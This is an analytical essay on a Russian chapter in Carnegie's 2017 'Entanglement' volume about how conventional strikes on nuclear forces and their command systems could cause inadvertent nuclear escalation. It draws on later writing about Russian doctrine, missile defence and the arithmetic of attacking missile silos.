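# Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov on Nuclear and Conventional Entanglement: A Russian Perspective

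## The chapter, its authors and the meaning of entanglement

"Entanglement as a New Security Threat: A Russian Perspective" is a chapter by Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, three Russian specialists on nuclear arms. It appears in *Entanglement*, a collection on how non-nuclear weapons affect the risk of nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington-based research institute, published the volume on 8 November 2017. James Acton, co-director of Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program, edited it. His short preface comes first, then the Russian chapter, a Chinese chapter by Tong Zhao and Li Bin, and a closing chapter on policy by Acton.

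The Russian authors argue that a conventional war between great powers, even a local one, could quickly escalate into a global nuclear war that no government wanted. Conventional weapons can increasingly reach nuclear forces and the systems that control them, and an attack on those targets may look like the start of a much larger attack. The chapter covers the Russian concept of "air-space war" (a large war fought mainly by air, missile and space-supported strikes), then conventional strikes on nuclear forces, then attacks on satellites. The authors mostly leave out cyber attacks because they thought secrecy ruled out discussing them in detail, and because they judged that the command systems of strategic nuclear forces were "in all probability" too isolated to be vulnerable.

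### Terms

In the preface, Acton defines entanglement as having three dimensions. The first is dual-use weapons, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as Russia's land-based Iskander missile. The second is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces and their support. Russia, for instance, keeps submarines armed with long-range nuclear missiles at the same bases as its general-purpose naval vessels. The third, which Acton considers the most important, is non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their C3I, such as a conventional cruise missile aimed at a radar used to detect nuclear attack.

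Command, control, communication and information (C3I) systems are the command posts, radio links, radars and satellites through which a government learns of an attack and orders a reply. Much of this equipment is dual-use. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, pointed out that US early-warning satellites both warn of a nuclear strike and trigger defences against conventional missiles. An enemy fighting a purely conventional war therefore has a reason to attack the satellites.

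Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov use "entanglement" more loosely than Acton does. They also count a limited nuclear strike in response to a conventional attack as a "form of entanglement", although such a strike is a decision to use nuclear weapons and does not require any mixing of forces. Their looser usage matters for judging how much of the danger they describe is unintended.

*Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), adopts the standard definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. In deliberate escalation, a government crosses the threshold on purpose, for example by firing one nuclear weapon to frighten an opponent into stopping. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate actions that were not meant to cause it. If the United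 States bombs a Russian naval base to sink surface ships and also destroys missile submarines in port, Moscow may conclude that an attack on its nuclear deterrent has begun, and act accordingly. *Non-Nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2017), the Carnegie Endowment's notice for a conversation between Arbatov and Acton, distinguishes two ways this can happen. A conventional operation may unintentionally endanger the opponent's deterrent, or the opponent may misread the operation as preparation for nuclear use.

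Two more terms are central to the argument. A non-nuclear disarming strike is an attack with conventional weapons meant to destroy most of an opponent's nuclear forces. Specialists also call it conventional counterforce, where "counterforce" means strikes on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Launch under attack means firing land-based missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. Satellites can detect a ballistic missile launch within the first few minutes of flight, and ground radars can confirm the missile's course ten to fifteen minutes before impact, leaving at most that long to decide whether to fire.

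The authors describe launch under attack as Russia's main, though not only, operational concept for a large nuclear war. They attribute this to the main component of Russia's arsenal, multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos. These missiles survive an attack if they are launched before it reaches them. Launching in time depends on the warning system, so damage to that system is alarming in itself.

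### From Posen to the Carnegie volume

The worry goes back to the last decade of the Cold War. Barry Posen (1982) argued in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they did not intend or want to make, and that they could guard against this pressure only if they recognised it. Posen, a political scientist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the case in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s. The book describes nuclear escalation as something that naturally accompanies land, naval or air warfare, even without an accident or a preference for nuclear weapons.

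Posen's clearest example was the US Navy's Maritime Strategy. The Navy planned to send attack submarines north early in a war to hunt Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. NATO's wider policy was to prolong the conventional phase of any war, but Posen told an interviewer in Filipoff's *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans* that sinking those submarines would have turned it into "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack". He feared that Moscow might then use a nuclear weapon as a warning to back off.

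The strategy's supporters answered that the threat raised the risks the Soviet Union would run by attacking and tied down Soviet attack submarines that might otherwise have gone after Atlantic shipping. Posen replied that the mere existence of the American submarines achieved this, so the Navy could hold the offensive in reserve and rely on its barriers between the Soviet bases and the Atlantic. The dispute remains open because, as Posen put it, "we never ran the experiment", and he knew of no deep study of the Soviet archives that would show what deterred whom.

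When the debate revived, American scholars applied it mainly to China. In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) built on Posen's work to ask how a conventional war with the United States would affect China's ability to retaliate. She concluded that Chinese leaders might reasonably fear an attempt to disarm them, and might see limited nuclear use as their least bad response despite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Talmadge thought even intense US conventional operations were unlikely to endanger China's intercontinental missiles directly, but much depended on whether Beijing would believe that.

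Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, praised Talmadge's military analysis but found the evidence on perception thin, because the Chinese views Talmadge cited were at least a decade old and came from strategic experts, not from the leaders who would decide. Leveringhaus also called the whole debate predominantly US-centric.

In his preface, dated July 2017, Acton observed that those writing about entanglement were almost all American and wrote almost only about a US-China war. He saw no obvious reason why entanglement should be less dangerous between the United States and Russia. He also thought the absence of Russian and Chinese voices was a serious weakness, because perceptions help drive escalation. Acton and colleagues therefore asked the Russian and Chinese teams how serious the escalation risks created by entanglement are, and how the teams' own views compare with those of their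 countries' strategic communities.

Both teams held interviews and workshops with current and former officials, military officers, people from the defence industry and independent analysts, all under a promise of anonymity. This probably made the participants more candid, but it also means that outsiders cannot follow up with them. Zhao and Li describe their procedure and often state what their interviewees thought. The Russian chapter does not describe its method, and its quotations come from speeches, doctrine and published articles.

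Readers can check much of the chapter through its 54 endnotes, which cite Russian military journals, newspapers and official documents. Statements about opinion are harder to check. For example, the authors cite no source when they write that a certain line of reasoning "is widely accepted in Russia", so readers have only the authors' standing to rely on.

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov rely on a passage by Sergei Sukhanov, a leading designer of strategic defence systems, to show that Russia might use nuclear weapons in a limited way to halt a conventional air campaign. In the PDF of the volume, the passage does not mention nuclear weapons; Sukhanov proposes "implementing the tasks facing air-space defense" on a limited scale. The Carnegie Endowment's web edition instead has "an operation of nuclear deterrence", which supports their reading much more strongly. Only Sukhanov's Russian text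 can show which translation is accurate.

### The authors

Much depends on the authors' standing, so their careers are a kind of evidence. Arbatov heads the Center for International Security at the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, and has written on nuclear strategy and arms control since around 1980. He was on the Soviet delegation that negotiated START I, the 1991 treaty reducing long-range nuclear arms, and later served as deputy chair of the defence committee in Russia's parliament.

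Dvorkin, a retired major general, had spent decades close to nuclear planning before he co-wrote the chapter, which discusses launch under attack. He helped to test the first Soviet nuclear missile submarines, then joined the Defence Ministry's Fourth Central Research Institute as a junior researcher in 1962, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Vladimir Dvorkin*. He directed the institute from 1993 to 2001 and worked as an expert on four nuclear arms treaties, according to Luxembourg Forum's *Dvorkin Vladimir*. The institute was the think tank of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. An author's note to one of his articles lists him as a main drafter of the nuclear section of Russian military doctrine.

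Topychkanov, the youngest of the three, joined the Nonproliferation Program at Carnegie's Moscow centre in 2006. He mostly researched nuclear weapons in South Asia, but he also contributed to the programme's earlier books on space weapons and missile defence, both of which the chapter cites.

These are establishment credentials, but the chapter is a dissent. Arbatov (2016) had set out part of it the year before in *The Hidden Side of the U.S.-Russian Strategic Confrontation*, published in *Arms Control Today*. He argued that Western analysts misjudge Moscow because they project their own ideas onto Russian planners. He wrote that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had made mutual vulnerability the basis of public U.S. strategy by 1967, while Soviet doctrine continued to assume victory in a global war until the 1970s. Soviet doctrine changed mainly because of arms control talks, since Moscow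 could not justify the treaties without conceding that nobody would win.

In 1990 Washington and Moscow jointly defined strategic stability as a relationship that removes incentives to strike first. According to Arbatov, the Russian military treated this definition as guidance for negotiators and never applied it to operational plans or weapons programmes. Nor, in his account, did the leadership accept that Russia's own nuclear posture might make war more likely in a crisis. He also noted that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff hold the three briefcases from which Russia can authorise a nuclear strike, and stressed that two of the three are top military officials. He did not yet use the word entanglement, but he called for limits on systems that blur the line between nuclear and conventional operations.

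### Rational war and unintended war

The 2017 chapter turns this criticism into a general thesis. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov challenge the belief that war is an instrument of policy, which they attribute to Russian politicians and military experts and trace to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. On this view, any use of force, including nuclear force, would follow from a rational decision. Nuclear war would devastate every great power, so none would choose it, and such a war is extremely unlikely. Calculations seem to confirm this, since neither Russia nor the United States could strike first and reduce the retaliation to a bearable level.

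The authors accept the calculations and agree that nuclear deterrence between the two countries is stable, in the sense that neither can disarm the other. They object that the calculations leave out how a war can come from a chain of military actions and reactions, in which each side believes it is only defending itself and takes the other's moves for aggression. Even if leaders act sensibly at each step on the information they have, the result may be a war nobody chose. Proof that no one would start a nuclear war deliberately therefore does not remove the danger. The authors note one exception to the Russian silence on the subject, the government's 2016 foreign policy concept, and they suspect that the new administration in Washington also overlooked the danger.

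In support, they cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, in which they judge that "sheer luck" prevented catastrophe at several points, even though neither side wanted war and both feared it. They also cite the Suez Crisis of 1956–57, the Berlin Crisis of 1961 and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, all of which carried some nuclear risk because both superpowers were involved.

This brief part of the chapter gives no details of the episodes and cites no historians. A defender of the Russian orthodoxy could answer that the leaders stopped in time in every case. The cases do show that crises can escalate further than governments intend. But American and Soviet forces never fought a war in which conventional weapons hit nuclear bases, so the argument about how the two powers would behave in one has to rest on reasoning about weapons and plans.

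Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argue that two trends have made luck more likely to run out. The first was that relations had worsened. Russian and NATO forces faced each other over Syria and Ukraine and across a region stretching from the Mediterranean to the Arctic, and tension between China and the United States was also rising, though it was less serious at the time. The second was that new non-nuclear weapons could threaten nuclear arms, their bases and their C3I, while strategists on both sides were reviving ideas of limited nuclear use. In *Entanglement*, a lecture given two months after the chapter was published, Arbatov (2018) named the same two causes and added that the new systems also erode the distinction between a local conflict and a global war.

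Zhao and Li answered the same two questions for China and concluded that the risks of inadvertent escalation are real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. They credited Chinese policy for the lower risk, chiefly the no-first-use pledge and tight central control over nuclear weapons. They too were more worried than most of their compatriots, who were optimistic. Cunningham and Fravel (2019) later found the same optimism in *Dangerous Confidence?*. China's strategic community, they reported, was confident that a conventional conflict need not turn nuclear, and equally convinced that nobody could control a nuclear war once it began.

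## Whether the United States could disarm Russia without nuclear weapons

Since at least 2013, senior Russian officials have said that American conventional weapons could destroy much of Russia's nuclear arsenal. A government that believes this may interpret an ordinary air campaign as the first stage of an attempt to disarm it. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov describe the officials' claim in their Carnegie Endowment chapter and reject most of it.

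### The official claims

In June 2013 Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, claimed that precision-guided conventional weapons could wipe out 90 percent of Russia's strategic forces within hours. In October 2014 President Vladimir Putin argued at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum for Russian and foreign experts, that if countries gave up nuclear weapons or cut them heavily, those with the best precision weapons would gain a clear military advantage. At the next year's meeting he said that "a strategy already exists for a so-called first disarming strike" and that long-range non-nuclear weapons were part of it.

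Pavel Sozinov, the chief designer at Almaz-Antey, the corporation that builds Russia's air-defence systems, gave the most detailed version in 2014. He expected that by 2015–16 the United States would have 6,500 to 7,000 cruise missiles (jet-powered weapons that fly low to their targets) able to reach key Russian sites. About 5,000 of them would be launched from the sea. He thought they could do "colossal damage" to strategic nuclear sites if fired in mass at the start of a war.

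These speakers had interests to defend. Putin made his 2014 remark to argue against further nuclear cuts, and Sozinov's company sells the defence against the threat he described. But Acton (2016), in *Russia and Strategic Conventional Weapons*, described a wider and growing concern among political leaders and military strategists.

The missile counts also partly support the official view. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov count 616 Tomahawk cruise missiles on four converted Ohio-class submarines, 500 on attack submarines and about 4,560 on 84 cruisers and destroyers, for a total of nearly 5,700 at sea, more than Sozinov's figure. This is probably closer to the maximum than to a normal load, because it assumes an average of 54 Tomahawks on each surface ship, and those ships need the same launch tubes for air-defence missiles. The Navy has since retired more than half of the 22 cruisers in the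 count while adding destroyers, so the surge in surface-fleet capacity that Russian officials feared has not happened.

### Air-space war

The claims rest on the concept of air-space war. Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine says the military's most important task is to warn of an "air-space attack" and be ready to repel it, but does not define the term. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov consider the possible meanings and find none convincing. If the attackers are aircraft and cruise missiles, space is involved only through satellites, which armies and navies use just as much. If they are ballistic missiles, the threat is sixty years old and nobody has a defence against a massive attack. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide through the upper atmosphere, spend little of their flight in space, and weapons that strike the ground from orbit did not exist when they wrote.

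Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov are most troubled that the theorists never say whether this war is nuclear. In a nuclear war, Russia's Air-Space Forces could warn of incoming missiles but could not repel them. For a non-nuclear war, the theorists seem to imagine days or weeks of Western air and missile strikes, as in Yugoslavia in 1999 or Iraq, with Russia defending itself and hitting back with conventional weapons. The authors doubt that such a war could stay conventional while bombs and missiles kept falling on strategic forces. They also judge that the United States had neither the means nor the plans to wage it against Russia.

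Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov attribute the concept's appeal to the interests of its promoters. Mutual assured destruction had made grand war plans pointless, and the end of the Cold War then removed the opponent against whom generations of Soviet officers and arms designers had measured themselves. Terrorists and rogue states were "not a noble substitute". American air power over Yugoslavia and Iraq gave officers and designers a worthy rival again, along with frightening threats to present to the politicians who set budgets.

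Air-space defence was accordingly the largest item in Russia's state armaments programme to 2020, at about 3.4 trillion rubles ($106 billion when the government announced it in 2011), or a fifth of the total. The plan included 28 regiments of S-400 air-defence missiles, 38 battalions of the newer S-500, up to 3,000 interceptor missiles and three new factories to make them.

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov offer no documents for this account of motives. *Moscow's Aerospace Theory of Victory* (2021), by Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli specialist on the Russian military, later presented a good deal of evidence for part of it. Adamsky cites Russian experts who blame commanders' ambitions and service interests for most of the roughly two dozen reorganisations of air defence between the Second World War and 2015. Between 2011 and 2015, officers of the new air-space defence service argued that defence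 should run separately from strikes on enemy bases, which would have kept their service independent. Their opponents wanted both under one command, which suited the air force and the regional commanders.

Adamsky, however, traces the idea to the late 1970s, when the Soviet General Staff concluded that an attack from air and space could achieve the aims of a war by itself. In response, it devised a "strategic operation for repelling aerospace aggression", in which air defences shoot down aircraft and missiles in flight while other forces strike the airfields, ships and command centres behind the attack. The fear of such an attack is therefore older than the campaigns in Yugoslavia and Iraq, though rivalry and budgets may explain how Russia organised its forces.

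Adamsky also partly answers the authors' question about nuclear weapons. The Soviet version of the operation already drew on nuclear-armed bombers and the strategic missile forces, so its planners had not chosen between a nuclear and a conventional war. In 2017 General Staff specialists wrote that the aerospace balance did not favour Russia. Adamsky infers that commanders rate their chances as low without nuclear weapons, and would probably turn to shorter-range nuclear weapons early. In 2023 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, likewise described Russian planning as moving towards a "unified strategic operation" with non-nuclear and nuclear components. The concept therefore looks less empty than the 2017 chapter suggests. It is a plan to fight with conventional weapons first, though many of those who would carry it out doubt that the conventional part would work.

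### Soft targets and hard ones

Whether a disarming strike is possible depends on the target. Soft targets include early-warning radars, the light shelters that house mobile missile launchers, submarines in port, bombers on airfields and command sites near the surface. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov agree with the Russian government that conventional weapons with enough range and good targeting could disable these targets fairly easily.

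Russia could shrink the list once it had warning. It could move its mobile launchers often and set out decoys, send submarines to sea under naval protection, disperse the bombers, and put short-range air defences around fixed sites. Even soft targets may take more missiles than planners expect. In *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a 2025 paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Kaushal and Dolzikova recount that Russian military officials thought the 59 Tomahawks fired at Syria's Shayrat airbase in 2017 were more than enough to wreck it, and were surprised when the base survived.

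Missile silos and deeply buried command centres are hard targets. Rogozin's 90 percent is out of reach unless the silos go too, because they hold the main component of Russia's arsenal. The official position is that conventional weapons threaten them. Some Russian specialists disagree, including staff of Defence Ministry institutes, and the authors rely on an October 2015 article by three of them, Dmitry Akhmerov, Yevgeny Akhmerov and Marat Valeev. It lists six obstacles to an attack on the silos with cruise missiles:

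- Conventional warheads are so much weaker than nuclear ones that each silo would need many.
- Jamming of the missiles' guidance would push the number up further.
- Strikes on several hundred targets across Russia would have to land together, or Russia could fire some of its missiles before losing them.
- The attacker would have to find out which silos had survived and hit them again.
- The operation would take more than one wave, and more than one day, so Russia could retaliate partway through.
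- Gathering the forces would take a long time and would be impossible to hide, so Russia could put its nuclear forces on high alert.

Later Russian estimates support the point about waves. According to Kaushal and Dolzikova, one fairly typical forecast of a regional war had NATO launching 1,500 cruise missiles in five or six waves. Each wave would therefore have 250 to 300 missiles to cover all types of target.

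### The arithmetic of a silo attack

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov calculate how many cruise missiles an attacker would need against Tatishchevo, a missile base with about 90 silos within range of launches from the Black Sea. They measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the missiles land. With a CEP of 5 metres, an attacker needs 14 missiles to be 95 percent certain of hitting one silo. With a CEP of 8 metres, it needs 35 per silo, or 3,150 for the whole base.

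Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov do not give the formula behind these figures, but a standard one reproduces them. Suppose a missile must land within a distance R of the silo's centre to count as a hit. Its chance of doing so is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

and the chance that at least one of n missiles succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ 4.32 × (CEP/R)²

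Fourteen missiles with an accuracy of 5 metres imply a lethal radius of 2.78 metres, and 35 missiles with an accuracy of 8 metres imply 2.81 metres. Because the two results are so close, the article's figures very probably come from this method with a lethal radius of about 2.8 metres. In practice, a missile would have to hit the silo's cover directly.

The same formula shows what happens if accuracy improves. The 3-metre row below is an extrapolation and does not come from the article.

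| Accuracy (CEP) | Missiles per silo | Missiles for 90 silos |
|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 35 | 3,150 |
| 5 metres | 14 | 1,260 |
| 3 metres | 5 | 450 |

The number of missiles needed rises with the square of the error, so a few metres change the total greatly. The chapter gives the total only for the least accurate case. With an error of 3 metres, the four Ohio-class submarines would carry more than enough missiles for every silo at Tatishchevo.

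Other assumptions in the calculation, that every missile works and that none is shot down, favour the attacker. Kaushal and Dolzikova report that Ukraine's armed forces claim to have intercepted about 67 percent of Russian cruise missiles of the main types. If Russian defences did as well, an attacker with 3-metre accuracy would need 19 missiles per silo instead of five, or about 1,700 for the base. Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each silo, an attack would leave four or five of the 90 missiles intact on average, and Russian silo missiles can carry several warheads each.

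The missile count therefore cannot settle the question by itself, and much of the argument depends on the other obstacles. Many of Russia's other missile bases lie beyond the range of sea-launched cruise missiles. Subsonic missiles take two to two and a half hours to arrive from forward positions, while a decision to launch under attack takes minutes. The build-up would also be hard to hide, especially in the Black Sea. The 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish straits keeps outside powers' submarines out of that sea and caps the tonnage of their surface warships there in peacetime.

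Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov thought boost-glide weapons could ease several of these problems, because they would reach their targets from the United States in under an hour, with little visible preparation. But they questioned whether the weapons would be accurate enough to destroy silos with conventional warheads, and whether the United States would buy the hundreds needed.

### Missile defence

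Russian officials add missile defence to the threat in two ways. In the simpler one, a conventional strike destroys 90 percent of the arsenal, the share Rogozin gave, and American interceptors shoot down the 50 to 60 missiles that survive. Lieutenant General Viktor Poznikhir, a senior General Staff officer, told a Moscow conference in April 2017 that the United States and its allies had more than 300 interceptors and would have more than 1,000 by 2020. On those figures, each surviving missile would have faced five or six interceptors in 2017 and about 18 in 2020.

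This version depends on the 90 percent figure being right, and it has other weaknesses. It counts missiles, but a defender would have to stop several warheads and decoys from each one. It also adds together interceptors built for very different purposes. The Ground-Based Interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to protect the United States from intercontinental missiles, numbered 44 at the end of 2017. Most of the rest in the Russian count were THAAD interceptors, which defend a limited area against shorter-range missiles, and Standard Missile-3 interceptors on ships and in Europe. A total of 1,000 would therefore be a poor guide to how many Russian missiles the United States could stop.

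Moscow does not accept that the technical limits will last. In November 2020 the US Missile Defense Agency used a ship-launched Standard Missile-3 to destroy an intercontinental-range target in a test. Frank Rose, a former American official, told Kaushal and Dolzikova that Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, dismissed the argument that ship-based interceptors are too slow to catch Russian intercontinental missiles and expected the Americans to solve the problem. Kaushal and Dolzikova call this view highly questionable but not baseless, because a faster interceptor that Washington later cancelled would have had some use against Russian missiles, though only from positions that put the ship in unacceptable danger.

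American policy has since moved closer to what Russian officials said it was. The 2019 Missile Defense Review announced for the first time an intention to counter Russian and Chinese missiles, though only at regional level. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield, with space-based interceptors, to protect the United States itself against attack by "peer" adversaries. The programme became known as Golden Dome, and in May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion. The plan makes the Russian complaint about American intentions much harder to dismiss, but the simple argument still fails. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are within reach of a given launch site at any moment, and stopping even a modest salvo would take a very large fleet.

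The subtler Russian argument concerns a limited strategic strike, in which Russia would fire only a handful of missiles. Defences that could not stop a massive attack might still stop a strike of that size. Moscow would then have no nuclear response to a conventional offensive between doing nothing and launching a massive attack. This argument is much stronger than the simpler one because it does not depend on a successful disarming strike first.

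Kaushal and Dolzikova find the same problem for Russia in Europe. If European defences can shoot down most of the missiles aimed at a target, Russia must put nuclear warheads on several to be sure one arrives, and it can no longer control how much damage it does. They recommend that European governments explicitly tie their spending on air defence and long-range missiles to this Russian worry, to limit Moscow's use of nuclear threats. They admit that the same measures could make a war harder to control once it had begun.

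### Why the fear persists, and a proposed remedy

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov suggest that Russian leaders still fear a conventional disarming strike, impractical as it is, because they doubt their own threat to answer it with nuclear weapons. A massive nuclear response would bring massive American nuclear retaliation, so Washington might gamble that Moscow would never order one. The United States would not have to disarm Russia at once. It could destroy radars and submarines over several days, with no single loss serious enough to justify national suicide. The authors see Russia's spending on air-space defence, conventional missiles and limited nuclear options as an attempt to avoid choosing between accepting such losses and starting a massive nuclear exchange. But they also think that by dwelling on the conventional threat, Moscow may persuade Washington that Russia is reluctant to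 use nuclear weapons, and so encourage the campaign it fears.

Later Russian writing suggests that few senior officers expect to lose the whole arsenal. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, treats the danger as distant. The concern they identify is that Russia's ability to retaliate could fall from assured to minimal. Russian authors also increasingly describe a different scenario, in which conventional missiles are used alongside accurate, low-yield nuclear warheads and hit some of the targets that once required a nuclear weapon. The 2015 silo calculations do not cover this scenario because they assume an attacker using only conventional weapons.

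Russia's purchases fit the calmer view. It is still putting new missiles into silos, including at Tatishchevo, where Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive*, the log of a specialist website, records the deployment of Yars missiles in December 2025. On 12 May 2026 it tested the much-delayed Sarmat, a heavy missile meant to replace the Soviet-era Voevoda. The launch was the Sarmat's first known successful flight since April 2022, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). A government that expected cruise missiles to destroy its silos within hours would have little reason to keep investing in them, unless it was confident of launching first.

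Arbatov (2013) had already argued in *Strategic Dialogue* that the way to break the deadlock between Washington and Moscow was an agreement on long-range conventional weapons rather than missile defence. For cruise missiles, the 2017 chapter proposes only transparency agreements, with no limit on numbers. The United States would notify Russia, and give a credible innocent explanation, before moving aircraft and surface ships to forward positions or sending more cruise-missile submarines to sea than usual. Russia could treat a build-up without notice as a warning and put its forces on high alert.

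The proposal addresses the right problem, since an attacker would need surprise above all and would have great difficulty achieving it. It would work best in peacetime. In a crisis the United States would probably send ships and aircraft forward to reassure its allies, and any explanation would sound suspicious to Russian leaders. The resulting Russian alert could in turn alarm Washington. Submarines are another difficulty, because navies keep their movements secret and Russia would have little means of checking what the United States told it.

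## How a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it

A conventional disarming strike on Russia would probably fail. But even without one, a war could turn nuclear if Moscow mistook ordinary operations for the start of such a strike, or if Washington misread a Russian attack. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov describe four ways this could happen: through shared bases, early limited nuclear strikes, boost-glide weapons and attacks on satellites.

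### Shared bases and dual-use weapons

Russia's long-range bombers, which share airfields with its other military aircraft, face the same danger as its missile submarines in port. If NATO bombed these bases in a war in Eastern Europe or the Arctic, Moscow could not quickly tell whether Washington had meant to destroy the nuclear forces there. It would also have a reason to use its remaining nuclear weapons before losing them too. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think attacks on such sites would "most likely" lead to rapid nuclear escalation.

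Unintended escalation could also begin far from any base. Russia's bombers fly conventional missions, but in a war Moscow might also send some on patrol with nuclear weapons so that they would survive an attack on their airfields. A NATO pilot would have trouble telling the two kinds of flight apart. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov see a similar risk in attempts to hunt Russia's nuclear-armed submarines in the Arctic, the North Atlantic and the Pacific, a danger Posen described in the 1980s.

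The least convincing step in this scenario is that losing some weapons would lead Russia to use others. An attack on one or two bases would leave Russia's silos, mobile missiles and submarines at sea intact, and Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov hold that neither country can disarm the other. A government that knows this can wait before deciding whether to use its remaining weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine later attacked its bombers and warning radars, although Moscow might interpret the same damage very differently if American forces had caused it.

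Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov expect the danger to arise first with tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Russia would deliver them with the same Iskander and Kalibr missiles and the same aircraft that carry conventional warheads, so NATO could hit nuclear weapons by accident. It might also attack their depots and command posts on purpose. If Russia fired an Iskander from Kaliningrad at the American missile-defence site in Poland, NATO would not know whether the warhead was nuclear, since Russians openly say the missile could attack the site with either kind. There is a Soviet precedent for acting on suspicion. According to the paper, Soviet commanders until the mid-1980s expected to use hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons as soon as they learned that NATO was preparing a nuclear strike.

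Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov say that Russia's nuclear and conventional forces have shared bases since Soviet times for economy and administrative convenience, not to make NATO afraid of bombing them. They cite no source for this. They suspect that China may have mixed its forces for protection, but Zhao and Li, in the Chinese chapter of the volume by Acton and colleagues, say that it did not. They add that China has since noticed the protective benefit and become reluctant to separate its forces. Russian planners could also come to see this benefit, whatever the original reason for the shared bases.

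### Limited strategic strikes

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov imagine American forces bombing airfields, naval bases and command sites to win a conventional war. Moscow mistakes this for an attack on its nuclear forces. It either replies with a few nuclear weapons or fires first at the ships and aircraft it believes are about to disarm it, then relies on Washington to keep the American reply small. Russia would most likely aim a limited strategic strike at the United States itself, to make Washington stop fighting.

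Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov take this reasoning from a 2016 article by Dmitry Akhmerov, Yevgeny Akhmerov and Marat Valeev, the specialists who did the silo calculations. They wrote that the first strike should "sober" the aggressor and not "embitter" it, and that if the aggressor fought on, Russia would use more weapons with higher yields. They thought the United States was more likely to reply with a limited strike than a massive one, because Americans had invented the idea of limited nuclear war.

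The origin of a concept is weak evidence of what a president would order after nuclear explosions on American soil, especially if more Russian missiles stood ready to follow. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think the president might respond with a large-scale attack, which Russia would answer in kind. They call these ideas "as artificial as they are dangerous" and worry about what would happen if advisers presented them in a crisis to a "cocky, inexperienced, and strategically ignorant leader".

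No public official Russian or American document of the time mentioned limited strategic strikes for this purpose. The evidence comes from experts at institutes linked to the Defence Ministry. Acton said that Western analysts, at least those without access to secret information, seemed to have missed the discussion altogether.

A limited strategic strike by Russia is inadvertent escalation only if Russia mistakes a conventional campaign for an attempt to disarm it. If Russia understands the campaign correctly but is losing and strikes to end the war, the escalation is deliberate. American restraint in choosing targets might prevent the mistake, but it would do little to stop a Russian government facing defeat from striking.

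### What Russian doctrine permits

In its 2014 Military Doctrine, Russia reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack threatened the existence of the state. Dvorkin (2015) observed that the main conditions for nuclear use had not changed from the previous version. The doctrine did not specify what would count as such a threat or how many nuclear weapons Russia might use.

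In June 2020 President Putin signed a separate document on nuclear deterrence, which CNA, an American research organisation, translated as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). It has the same general threshold but also lists four situations that could lead to nuclear use. One is an attack, nuclear or not, on critically important state or military sites whose loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation. A conventional missile that hit an early-warning radar could qualify, even if the attacker only wanted to clear a path for aircraft. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, considered the document mainly a clarification, with little new policy. If that is right, Russia's planners already took such attacks seriously when the Carnegie chapter appeared.

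Putin replaced the document on 19 November 2024. The new version, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, official English text, 2024), keeps the condition about retaliation sites almost unchanged but lowers the general threshold. A conventional attack now has to create only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

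The revision also added a condition under which Russia may consider nuclear use when it has reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have launched in large numbers and crossed its border. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov had complained in 2017 that nobody would define the "means of air-space attack". The 2024 text lists some, none based in orbit and most able to carry conventional warheads. A NATO air campaign against Russian territory could meet this condition on its first night, before any bomb had landed near a nuclear weapon.

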